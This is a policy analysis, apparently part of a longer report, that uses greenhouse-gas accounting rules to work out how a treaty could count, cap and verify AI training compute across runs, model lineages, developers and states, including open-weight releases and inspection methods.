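GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* illustrates this with an electrical appliance. Suppose a hotel buys refrigerators that will last ten years, and a power station emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to run them. The maker and the retailer each report the refrigerators' expected lifetime emissions in the year they sell them.

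| Company | Scope | Tonnes reported in the first year | Tonnes reported over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Hotel | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Refrigerator maker | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Retailer | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of the reports | | 220 | 400 |
| Actual emissions | | 10 | 100 |

The overlap is deliberate because each company can help reduce the same emissions. The maker can design a more efficient refrigerator, the retailer can stock it, and the hotel can use less electricity. GHG Protocol accepts the double counting when the figures are used only for disclosure or for tracking a company's progress towards its own target, but it warns against adding up scope 3 figures to get a region's total. When a reduction earns credits or money, GHG Protocol calls for contracts that give the reduction to one owner.

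Critics think the overlap does more harm than that. The GHG Management Institute's *Myth busting* argues that making everyone responsible for everything leaves nobody responsible. The institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* calls for narrower boundaries because totals under the current standards aren't comparable even between companies in the same industry.

The critics' point matters more for a compute cap than for disclosure, because a developer whose total included all the compute of its suppliers and customers could break the law through training it had no power to stop.

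### Whose joint venture is it?

Before a company sorts its emissions into scopes, it has to decide which operations are its own. Since 2001, the Protocol has let companies choose between two approaches, equity share and control. Under equity share, a company counts each operation's emissions in proportion to its economic interest in the operation, which is usually the percentage it owns. Under the control approach, it counts all the emissions from operations it controls and none from the others. Control can be financial, meaning the power to direct an operation's policies in order to profit from it, or operational, meaning full authority over how it runs.

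The choice makes a large difference to joint ventures. For example, companies X and Y might each own half of a venture that emits 200,000 tonnes a year.

| Approach | X counts as its own | Y counts as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Financial control, held jointly | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Operational control, with X running the venture | 200,000 | 0 |
| Operational control, with the venture running itself | 0 | 0 |

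In the last case, neither owner counts the emissions in scope 1 or 2, and they can appear only under the owners' scope 3 investments. Because each company chooses its own method, X could use operational control while Y uses equity share. If X runs the venture, the two companies would then report a combined 300,000 tonnes.

Rented buildings have the same problem, which matters for AI because developers rent so much of their computing capacity. The GHG Protocol publishes separate tables for tenants and owners, and under an ordinary operating lease both companies can follow the rules and still count the same emissions twice under scope 2, or leave them out of it. If the tenant uses operational control and the owner uses financial control, both report the data centre's electricity as their own scope 2. If the tenant uses financial control and the owner uses operational control, neither reports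 it as scope 2.

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) describes a working draft that would remove some of this freedom. The draft would drop equity share, used by only 2% of companies that disclosed to CDP in 2023, and recommend financial control. Companies could still use operational control if they explained why. They could leave out sources only up to 1% of scope 1 and 1% of scope 2, much less than the 20% Erben and colleagues suggested for training compute.

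These changes are sensible, but they are taking a long time. The current edition dates from 2004. GHG Protocol had planned to publish a complete draft in mid-2026, but then decided to merge its company standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and now plans to consult the public in the second quarter of 2027. A compute cap would need a single boundary rule from the start, because developers and cloud companies would otherwise choose whichever rule gave them the lower count.

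### Product footprints

A product footprint adds up one product's emissions across many companies, as a lineage total adds up the compute behind one model. A refrigerator's footprint includes emissions from mining the ore, making the steel, assembly, transport, the electricity the refrigerator uses and its disposal. A manufacturer that sells to other businesses may count emissions only up to the factory gate, leaving out electricity use and disposal, so two accurate footprints for the same refrigerator can differ several-fold.

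Most of the data for a manufacturer's footprint comes from other firms. If a steelmaker won't provide any, the manufacturer uses an industry average, and the footprint no longer shows whether the steel it bought was clean or dirty. A developer that builds on a model with undisclosed training compute has the same problem, but an average would be even less informative because training compute varies by many orders of magnitude between models.

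When one factory makes both refrigerators and freezers, emissions accountants also have to divide its emissions between the two products, whether by weight, price or number of units. Dividing a hyperparameter sweep's compute among four models is a similar problem, and emissions accountants haven't found a uniquely correct answer either.

### Why national totals can add up

National inventories avoid most of this overlap because they count emissions by territory. The power station's 10 tonnes count once, in the country where it stands, even if the hotel's owner, the refrigerator maker and the retailer are all foreign. Emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping still fall outside every national total. Governments report them separately because no country wanted to be responsible for emissions over the ocean.

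Knowing where a reduction happened isn't enough to decide which country gets credit for it. Suppose country A would have emitted 100 million tonnes, but country B pays for a project there that cuts this to 95 million. B emits 80 million at home. If A counts the reduction because it happened there and B counts it because it paid, they claim 95 and 75 million, or 170 million together, when they emitted 175 million.

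The Paris Agreement's answer is the corresponding adjustment. Under UNFCCC's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* (2021), the text that countries agreed in Glasgow under the UN climate convention, the country that transfers a reduction adds it back to its balance and the country that uses it subtracts it. In millions of tonnes:

| | Inventory | Adjustment | Balance |
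|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 95 | +5 | 100 |
| Country B | 80 | −5 | 75 |
| Both | 175 | 0 | 175 |

The adjustments don't change the inventories, which still record where emissions occurred. As UNFCCC's *Article 6.2 Reference Manual* explains, they change only a separate balance that countries use to track progress towards their targets. This balance reflects which country may claim an emission reduction.

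Accounting also needs a rule for timing, because some countries have a target for only one year, such as 2030, and could buy a decade's worth of reductions and use them all in that year. Under one permitted method, a country divides the total by the number of years elapsed and subtracts the average from its emissions in the target year. If it used 50 million tonnes of bought reductions over ten years, it could subtract only 5 million. A compute treaty that checked compliance only every fifth year would need a similar rule.

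### One training run in four ledgers

Suppose a developer in state A trained a base model last year with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This year it trains the same weights with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, performing 3 × 10^24 in its own data centre at home and 1 × 10^24 in one rented from a cloud company in state B. Each state counts the compute performed on its territory, and customers count the compute they rent.

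| Ledger | Entries for this year's run | Total | How FLOP could appear twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 3 × 10^24 at home, 10^24 in B | 4 × 10^24 | Both sites report the whole run |
| Developers | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | The cloud company also counts what it hosted |
| States | 3 × 10^24 for A, 10^24 for B | 4 × 10^24 | A also counts what its developer ordered abroad |
| Lineage | 4 × 10^24, plus 6 × 10^24 from the base model | 10^25 | Another model built on the same base counts it again |

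Every operation performed this year appears in all four ledgers, which is harmless unless someone adds them up. For a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the sum would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The first three totals should match, so inspectors can compare them to detect undeclared compute. If all the data centres in the treaty reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP and all the developers reported 4 × 10^24, inspectors would know that somebody had used 10^24 FLOP without declaring it. Company emissions reports can't provide this check because their overlaps are too large and irregular. Developer ledgers couldn't provide it either if partners in a joint project each counted the whole project, unless they marked the shared FLOP so that a government could remove the duplicates.

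The lineage ledger will never match the others. If the developer also trains a coding model from the same base with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, that model's total is 8 × 10^24. The two lineage totals then add up to 1.8 × 10^25, although the chips performed only 1.2 × 10^25 over both years, because both totals include the base model's compute. As with scope 3, this double counting is fine as long as each total is compared only with its own limit.

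States A and B could also borrow the idea of a separate balance. The territorial record would still show 3 × 10^24 for A and 10^24 for B, but an adjustment in the separate balance would move B's share to A, giving A 4 × 10^24 and B zero. Inspections under the treaty could then be organized by territory, while the training still counted toward the total of the customer's state.

### How the records have failed

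International carbon trading provides discouraging evidence about whether governments will keep good records. Countries that trade emission reductions under the Paris Agreement must submit a report on each arrangement, which UN reviewers then check. By April 2026, 20 countries had submitted reports and reviewers had completed five reviews. The reviewers found inconsistencies with the reporting rules in all five, according to *A tick the box exercise?* (2026) by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. In June, Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) reported that reviewers had still found inconsistencies in every review to date.

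Five is a small number, and these were first attempts at a new form. An inconsistency usually means that a country left out required information, and it doesn't prove that two countries claimed the same tonne. Some governments attribute the results to temporary early problems, while others see a structural failure.

A more worrying problem is that the reviewers aren't allowed to judge the quality of the credits, or even whether the information is credible, and they can't enforce corrections. They met in October 2024 and should have published their five reports within about four weeks, but took seven months. Countries can also trade credits before reporting them. In July 2025, Switzerland completed a purchase of credits from a cookstove project in Ghana, and nine months later the UN platform still had no information about it. A delay like that would make a per-run cap useless, since a large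 cluster can finish a banned run within days.

Credits can be wrong even when the ledgers balance, because each credit depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Suppose the project in country A really saved 2 million tonnes instead of 5 million. A's inventory is then 98 million, its adjusted balance is 103 million, and B still claims 75 million. The totals agree at 178 million. A must find the missing 3 million tonnes elsewhere if it has a strict target. If its target is loose, nobody makes up the shortfall, and the world emits 3 million tonnes more than if B had made the full cut at home.

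Some of the sharpest disputes are about forests. Suriname is trying to sell credits based on results from a UN forest protection scheme that wasn't designed as a market, and Carbon Market Watch doubts that such credits can meet the rules. The review of Suriname's report began at the same time as the other five, but its results were still unpublished in April 2026.

A compute treaty should therefore avoid giving developers credits for training they say they decided against. Such credits would give developers a strong incentive to announce enormous runs and then cancel them. Trading parts of a fixed allowance is safer, because inspectors only have to know what training each developer did.

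Inventories can also miss emissions altogether. Surveys from aircraft and satellites have repeatedly found more methane over oil and gas fields than official figures show, partly because standard leak rates don't capture a small number of very large leaks. A hidden data centre would be a similar problem for compute, since better formulas for declared training wouldn't help find it.

Production can also move to places with looser rules, which is called leakage. If a European steelworks that emits 2 million tonnes closes and a foreign one emits 2.5 million making the same amount of steel, the emissions in Europe's inventory fall by 2 million tonnes while the world's rise by half a million. The EU has tried to prevent this with free allowances for exposed industries and a carbon charge on certain imports, including steel and cement. The import charge works because steel has to pass through customs.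 A developer that trained a model outside a compute treaty could bring the weights home over the internet, so a treaty would have to restrict the use or possession of the model, as Miotti's does.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whether it comes from one chimney or a hundred, because it all ends up in the same atmosphere. The total is therefore the right thing to limit, and it makes sense to let one factory emit more if another emits less. Compute is different when the worry is a single dangerous model, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would probably have abilities that none of a hundred models trained with 10^24 FLOP each would have. Cancelling the hundred smaller runs therefore wouldn't make up for the large one.

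The comparison with greenhouse gases works better for caps on a developer or a state, which aim to slow the overall pace of research, because experiments in different laboratories add up to some extent. But these caps would count 10^26 FLOP of useful experiments the same as 10^26 FLOP of pointless ones, whereas any two tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable.

Emissions accountants also have an outside check that compute regulators lack. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and compare its rise with what countries report. Training compute leaves no such trace, apart from the electricity used and the model produced.

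Copying is the most serious problem for the analogy with product footprints. If a factory emits 1,000 tonnes to make 10,000 refrigerators, each refrigerator's share is a tenth of a tonne, and making another 10,000 means emitting more. A developer can train a model once with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and copy it 10,000 times with almost no additional compute. Dividing the training compute among the copies would give each one 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval, even though each copy could do everything the original could. A lineage ledger therefore has to record the full 9 × 10^24 FLOP for each copy.

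## What happens to a model's compute count when its weights are released?

After an open-weight release, anyone can download a model's weights, run them and train them further. Running them adds no training compute, but further training does. A cap therefore has to specify whose count includes that compute and what count the next user starts from.

There are three main options. Under a freeze, the developer's entry in the ledger stays at its release-day figure, and later work by others is never added. Under transfer, whoever retrains the model starts from its full compute total. Under reset, the next user starts from zero.

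### A relay between three groups

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and three groups, one after another, each want to add 9 × 10^23 FLOP to the same model. The first group trains it from random weights and publishes the trained weights. The second downloads them, trains the model further and publishes the result, and the third does the same.

| Rule | Second group starts at | Second group may add | Most compute the final model can contain |
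|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | All 9 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Transfer | 9 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Freeze alone | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

If the count resets, each group truthfully reports 9 × 10^23 FLOP and obeys the law, yet the final model's training has used 2.7 times the limit. With ten groups, the total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The lineage formula still applies when a model passes from one owner to another. If the second group uses its whole 10^23, the third can't train that version further, though it could go back to the first group's release and add 10^23 to that.

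Freezing settles only the first group's count. It is necessary because otherwise strangers could push a developer over the cap. A rival could do so with a run of slightly more than 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $220,000 under Denain and Wu's mid-range assumptions. But a freeze is compatible with either reset or transfer, so a treaty that only froze the publisher's count would not settle the outcome of the relay.

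A reset would also leave open how much more training the first group may do if it downloads the model after the second and third groups have trained it further. The first group's frozen entry of 9 × 10^23 FLOP covers an earlier set of weights. The treaty would have to specify whether the group now has 10^23 FLOP left, a new allowance of 10^24, or nothing.

A cap also raises the question of who is responsible if a stranger trains the published model past the limit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have put some of that responsibility on the original developer. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to plan how to test whether other people's modifications could make it dangerous. The duty to be able to shut a model down would have applied only to copies the developer controlled, since a developer can't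 shut down copies on other people's computers. A cap could divide responsibility similarly, with the publisher answering for the compute figure it reports and the next user for any compute they add.

### Does it matter who trains the model next?

Under the rule Casper and colleagues propose, the count would restart when an unrelated developer builds on released weights. A developer would count the compute it uses itself, buys or obtains through partners, but not the compute behind open models and data that it gets free from others. In the relay, three unrelated groups could therefore reach 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

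Casper and colleagues give two reasons for the exemption. First, records of where open models and data came from are so patchy that it's often impossible to find out how much compute went into producing them. Second, anyone can use these models and data without effort, so they set a minimum level of capability available to everybody.

The first reason is good for old models and web data, but weaker for models trained under a cap, because their developers must know their totals to show that they complied. The second works for a regulatory threshold, which aims to find out what a developer has added to the existing stock. It fails in the relay because each release raises the minimum that every developer can start from. After the first group publishes its weights, everyone has a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. After the second group publishes, everyone has one trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP,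 and the third group can start from that model without counting the compute already used.

Casper and colleagues recognize that a developer could publish a half-finished model just to stop its compute from being counted. They suggest that regulators keep counting a resource if the same developer released it recently, for example within the six months before it began developing the new model. Because they treat formal partners as one developer, this exception would also cover three companies with a contract to pass the model along.

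Six months is a short wait under a cap. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, publish it, wait a little over six months, and resume training it with the compute count back at zero. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, each stage would take about 25 hours, so the developer could run the whole relay alone in slightly more than a year, nearly all of it waiting. Over five years, it could put about 9 × 10^24 FLOP into the model.

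The developer would have to give its weights to competitors at every stage, which would deter most companies. It might not deter a government-funded laboratory, or a company that earns its money from chips or cloud services. Three groups could also pass a model along under an unwritten agreement, and inspectors would have to prove that the agreement existed.

The EU treats the original developer more strictly. The European Commission regards a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer can't reset the compute count by publishing the weights or waiting. If the first group ran the relay alone, the EU would count one model with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

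The guidelines apply a different test when an outsider modifies the model. The Commission decides who counts as an outsider partly by looking at who controls the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service, the developer may keep control throughout, whereas a group that downloads published weights has full control of its copy.

The distinction can also favour the original developer. Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the law's duties. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) thinks an outsider that significantly changes such a model after the 2025 date must comply for its modified version immediately. The original developer could argue that its own changes are part of the old model and that the later deadline still applies. If a cap exempted old models like this, their developers could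 continue training them while everyone else had to stop.

### Does it matter how much the next group adds?

Under the EU's one-third rule, an outsider becomes a modified model's legal provider if it adds more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the relay, the second group adds 100% of the earlier total and the third adds 50%, so both become providers. A fourth group with the same plan would add 9 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^24, which is exactly a third, so it wouldn't become a provider.

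The example assumes that "original model" means the version each group downloads, but the guidelines don't address chains of modifications. If the phrase always refers to the first group's model, the line stays at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the fourth group crosses it easily. Under the example's reading, five groups in a row could each add 30%, and the model's training compute would grow from 9 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP without any of them becoming a new provider.

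The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed to train a model on a given amount of data is proportional to its number of parameters. Adapting a model with 100 billion parameters to a set of legal documents takes ten times as much compute as adapting one with 10 billion. A fixed limit could therefore make someone a provider for adapting the larger model but not for doing the same job with the smaller one. A fraction is a fair way to decide who should write documentation, but under a cap it would allow the most additional compute for the biggest models. Outsiders could add more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 10^26 to train, which is over thirty times the MIRI draft's limit on a whole training run.

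Becoming a provider doesn't stop the relay in any case. The second and third groups would owe documentation only for their own changes, and most of that duty would disappear if they published their versions under a free licence. The EU's count includes the compute used to produce inherited weights, but the third group's total of 2.7 × 10^24 is far below the 10^25 at which the stricter duties begin. If every number in the relay were ten times larger, the second group would reach 1.8 × 10^25 and would owe those duties.

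The guidelines also cover outsiders who don't know how much compute went into the model they are modifying and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 is the level at which the EU generally starts to regard a model as general-purpose. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that knows this can use 3 × 10^24 before it becomes a provider, but a company that doesn't can use only 3.3 × 10^22, about 90 times less. A cap with a transfer rule would need a similar default, since otherwise people would prefer to start from models with no records. The safest default is to treat a model with unknown compute as having reached the cap.

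In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects outsiders to cross the one-third line only in exceptional circumstances. The rule is meant to exempt nearly all fine-tuning. A relay is the kind of exception it would cover, but the rule cannot be used to forbid one.

SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning, which, unlike the EU's one-third threshold, didn't rise with the original model's compute. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (one above 10^26 operations) with at least 3 × 10^25 more operations created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

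To test the bill on the relay, the numbers have to be a hundred times larger. The first group trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, so the bill doesn't cover it. The second group adds another 9 × 10^25, which is three times the second threshold, but that threshold applies only to fine-tuning a model that is already covered. Whether the bill covers the second group therefore depends on whether its model counts as trained with 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.8 × 10^26, and the definition doesn't specify. If inherited compute counts, the second group's model exceeds the ordinary threshold. If it doesn't, the bill never covers any of the three groups, even though training the final model took 2.7 × 10^26 operations in total.

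The second threshold would matter only if the first group had gone over 10^26 itself. It was designed for people who build on a very large model, and it works better for that purpose than the EU's fraction. It does not protect against several groups that together build a very large model from smaller contributions.

The bill also defined a fine-tuned "derivative" as a version that took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out all fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, probably by mistake. At $2.2 million for 10^24 operations, someone could add about 4.5 × 10^24 operations to a covered model for just under $10 million and produce something that was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. A cap with both a compute test and a cost test would have to make sure that every model fell into one category or the other.

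### Models already over the cap

Many models would already exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP when it took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 as of mid-2025, including two with published weights: DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The number must be higher now, and projections for the very largest models allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the number would nearly double each year. If the number of models above 10^24 FLOP has grown at the same rate since mid-2025, there are now roughly 120 to 250, though growth at this lower level could well be faster or slower.

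The count also depends on where the cap is set. At 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models by July 2025, with another 126 possible, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, the model led the open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Training it almost certainly took more than 10^24 FLOP, because DeepSeek-V3 had used three times that much two years earlier.

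A strict transfer rule would bar all further training of these models. People would keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, but nobody could legally train it further to fix its flaws. The ban would also be very hard to enforce for small training runs, since the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

Under a reset, however, the first group to download the model could add up to 10^24 FLOP to it, and so could every group after that. The models closest to being dangerous would have the same allowance as new ones.

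Scher and colleagues apply their limit of 10^23 FLOP per post-training run to any training of a model made before the treaty. They accept that it's "not feasible to prevent people from using" weights that are already public, but think large modifications can be prevented.

For R1, 10^23 FLOP is about 2.5% of the compute already used to train the model. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 used about eight times that much, so nobody could repeat it under the treaty. Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, at about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would also exceed the limit. But 10^23 FLOP is more than enough for narrow purposes. It is about 80 times what it took to generate R1's answers and train a 32-billion-parameter student model on them, so someone could probably add one dangerous skill to an old model within the limit.

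The draft's limit has two weaknesses. It applies to each run separately, so ten groups could each add 10^23 FLOP to R1 in turn, for a total of 10^24. As with other chained runs, inspectors could refuse the later ones, but there is no rule for when they should. The limit also covers every old model, however small. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP the day before the treaty took effect could get only 10^23 FLOP in each later run, while a developer starting from random weights could use ten times as much.

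Both problems would go away if each old model had a single allowance for all future training that passed to the next user along with the weights. The allowance could be 10^23 FLOP or the amount the model has left under the cap, whichever is larger.

| Compute before the treaty | Strict transfer | MIRI draft | Single allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9.9 × 10^23 in total | 10^23 per run | 9.9 × 10^23 in total |
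| 9.5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 in total | 10^23 per run | 10^23 in total |
| 4 × 10^24 (R1) | None | 10^23 per run | 10^23 in total |

Taking the larger amount avoids the odd result that a model just under the cap could receive less new training than one at four times the cap. The drawback is that R1's total could rise to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This seems minor compared with being able to repair R1, since everyone can already download it.

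Any special treatment for old models gives developers a reason to train and publish as much as they can before the treaty takes effect. A drafter could weaken that incentive by limiting the special treatment to models trained before an earlier date, such as the day negotiations were announced.

### What release changes under each unit

Publishing a model's weights puts its abilities beyond the developer's control, but the training compute still counts toward the company and country where the chips ran, because the people who download the weights performed none of the training operations.

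Suppose a developer in state A trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a company in state B downloads them and trains the model further with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Unit | Publisher's side | Downloader's side | Does the earlier compute follow the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 | No |
| Lineage, with transfer | 9 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
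| Developer | 9 × 10^23 in its yearly total | 9 × 10^23 in its yearly total | No |
| State-year | 9 × 10^23 for A | 9 × 10^23 for B | No |

A per-run cap restarts the count at zero with every run, whether or not the model's weights have been published. Only a lineage cap with transfer counts the second model as containing twice as much training as the first.

Under a developer cap, developers could use release to avoid a rule that makes partners each count a joint project in full. If ten developers, each with a yearly allowance of 10^26 FLOP, train the same weights in turn and each publish the result, with no contract between them, the model can reach 10^27 FLOP while every developer stays within its allowance. A developer can also publish a base model, wait for 50 other groups to add 10^23 FLOP each to their own copies, and adopt the best version. It would benefit from 5 × 10^24 FLOP of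 work that its own total doesn't include.

A state can benefit in the same way. A country with a small budget of 10^24 FLOP a year could download R1 and have a model that would have taken it four years to train, without using any of that budget. If governments adopted national budgets to keep rivals level, open releases would undo part of what they had negotiated.

How much a country or company gains from published models depends on how good they are. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. If these lags continued under a cap, a developer or state could use up its allowance and still be only months behind. They might not, because the companies that publish these models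 would have to train under the cap too.

Adding inherited compute to every downloader's yearly total would be the wrong fix. If 1,000 companies downloaded the model in the example, their combined totals would rise by 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the computation the chips performed. Developer and state totals measure how much training took place, and they stop being useful for that if they also count the models people possess.

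### Open research and the case for counting

The argument for leaving released models out of the count is mainly about who can do research. Pre-training a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $2 million, by the same mid-range estimate as before, but a university that starts from published weights can run an experiment of 10^22 FLOP for about $22,000. If the published model is already at the cap, a transfer rule makes that experiment illegal, even when the university wants to study how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

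EU law protects open models for related reasons. It excuses their developers from some paperwork because open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and because publishing the weights and design already provides a good deal of transparency. But if a model poses a systemic risk, its developer owes the full set of duties even if it has published the weights. Publication also never lowers a model's own compute count under EU law.

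The case for keeping the count after release starts with the fact that a release can't be undone. A regulator can order a company to stop training a closed model or withdraw it from sale. Once the weights are public, the regulator can only try to control what people do with their copies, and some of those people will be in countries outside the treaty. Resetting the count would therefore allow the most additional training for the models that regulators can least control. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company that had used 9 × 10^23 could add only another 10^23 to its closed model, but if it published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could add up to 10^24.

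Transfer is also simpler to apply, because a group starts from the same compute count whether it bought, stole or downloaded the weights. Under a reset or an exemption, regulators would have to decide what counts as an open release. The Commission's definition of a free and open-source licence excludes models that are for research only, or that require companies with very many users to get a separate licence. That makes sense for deciding who deserves less paperwork, but it has little to do with a cap, since a model under a research-only licence is just as easy to download and retrain.

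Transfer would still allow a lot of open research, because each copy has its own remaining allowance. A thousand universities could each add 10^23 FLOP to the first group's model in the relay, 10^26 in total, as long as none of them built on another's version. But they couldn't improve the model one after another, or merge two versions that had each used the full 10^23, since the merged model would contain 1.1 × 10^24. That is a real loss, because open developers often build on each other's models.

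Developers that publish their weights could leave more room for such work by stopping training early, without giving up much performance. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, stopping at 9 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24 raises prediction error by only about 1.6%. Stopping at 5 × 10^23 raises it by about 11% and leaves half the allowance for everyone who comes later. A treaty could require developers to stop early if they intend to publish, but a developer that decided to publish only after finishing its model would already have used the allowance.

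## What records does each unit need, and who could check them?

Every unit depends on figures that developers, cloud companies and governments report about themselves, but outsiders can check some of these figures much better than others. For example, a university that downloads a model under a transfer rule needs to know how much of the allowance is left, and it usually has to rely on the publisher's figure.

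| Unit | Records needed | Who holds them | What an outsider can confirm without seeing trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Chip logs, start and end times, code, checkpoints and both FLOP estimates | The developer; the data centre also has chip hours and electricity readings | The most FLOP the chips could have performed |
| Lineage | A register of models and their parents, with the compute of each stage and a copy or digital seal of the weights | Every developer in the chain | Whether published weights match their entry, and whether they resemble a known model that the entry leaves out |
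| Developer | Use of all owned and rented chips, cloud contracts, subsidiaries and joint projects | The developer, its cloud companies and its auditors | Total chip hours, but not always their purpose |
| State-year | A national register of chips, their locations and their operating hours | The government, data centres and chip sellers | How many chips stand at declared sites, and where the largest sites are |

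Hardware records reveal less than model records. A rival learns little from the number of chips a company used, but companies guard the number of parameters and the size of their training data. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors see all the code and data, but not take any storage device out of the building.

The amount of paperwork is also a problem. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues would let developers report averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. Under a cap, developers should still have to keep each chip's log so that inspectors can ask for a sample.

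### How far apart are the two estimates?

The simplest check is to compare the hardware-based estimate of a run's compute with the one based on parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues did this for 23 cases in which developers had published enough information to use both methods. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, plus or minus 0.68, so a twofold gap wouldn't be unusual.

A gap of that size leaves the legality of any model near a hard limit in doubt. It could depend on which average is used, and that choice shouldn't decide whether a company may train a model. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and a developer's two estimates are 8.5 × 10^23 and 1.19 × 10^24. The model is legal under the harmonic mean, which Erben and colleagues recommend, because that comes to 9.9 × 10^23. But the geometric mean, which they use to calculate measurement error, is just over 10^24, so by that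 measure the model is illegal.

The law should therefore name one method as the official count and use the other as a check. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But it requires measuring utilisation, because language model training typically reaches between 20% and 60% of the chips' peak speed. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the hours could be wrong by a factor of three. Current tools also can't measure utilisation separately for two programs that share a chip.

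A regulator also has to decide who bears the remaining error. It could approve runs only up to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so that an average-sized error wouldn't take them over the cap, but developers would lose almost 30% of their allowance. If it instead tolerated measured totals of up to 1.4 × 10^24, developers would soon treat that as the real cap. The first option is safer, because nobody can undo the training.

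Better records should reduce the error, because the 23 comparisons relied on what companies had chosen to publish and inspectors could see much more. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed version of the same method gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The example doesn't show how closely the hardware estimate would agree with either figure.

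Even if the two formulas agreed perfectly, the report could still be dishonest, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as a warning sign, but that threshold would catch only very clumsy misreporting.

An electricity meter is a more independent check. An H100-equivalent draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the facility's other equipment, according to the figures in Koopmanschap and Barten. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so it would use about 280 megawatt-hours. If the meter showed twice that, the developer would have to explain what else its chips were doing.

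Regulators could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. This is weak evidence, because a good result could equally come from a better algorithm.

### Cloud records, inspections and reruns

Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rented, for how long, and how fast the connections between the chips were, because they need this information for billing.

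The records show the most compute a customer could have used for training. Even at its full rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform only about 7 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A customer that rented 100,000 chip-hours therefore can't have used more than about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the cloud company could certify that it had stayed under a cap of 10^24. The records are much less useful for a customer that rented a million chip-hours. That customer could have trained one model with several times the permitted compute, or trained nothing and used the chips to run a chatbot.

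Regulators would have to combine records from every cloud company a developer rents from. Erben and colleagues note that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation from cloud companies. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google.

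Inspections can fill some of the gaps. Scher and colleagues propose continuous checks at every declared site, using inspectors in the building, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, physical inspections of data centres could start immediately, whereas most other methods need years of development. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years for developing secure monitoring built into the chips.

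Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared run. They would pick a stretch of training at random, load the checkpoint from its start, train with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If a run had 1,000 equal stretches and the records for 50 of them were false, repeating 59 stretches would catch at least one false record about 95% of the time, using about 6% as much compute as the original run.

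To protect trade secrets, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak anything. It would be hard for the United States and China to trust the same data centre that much.

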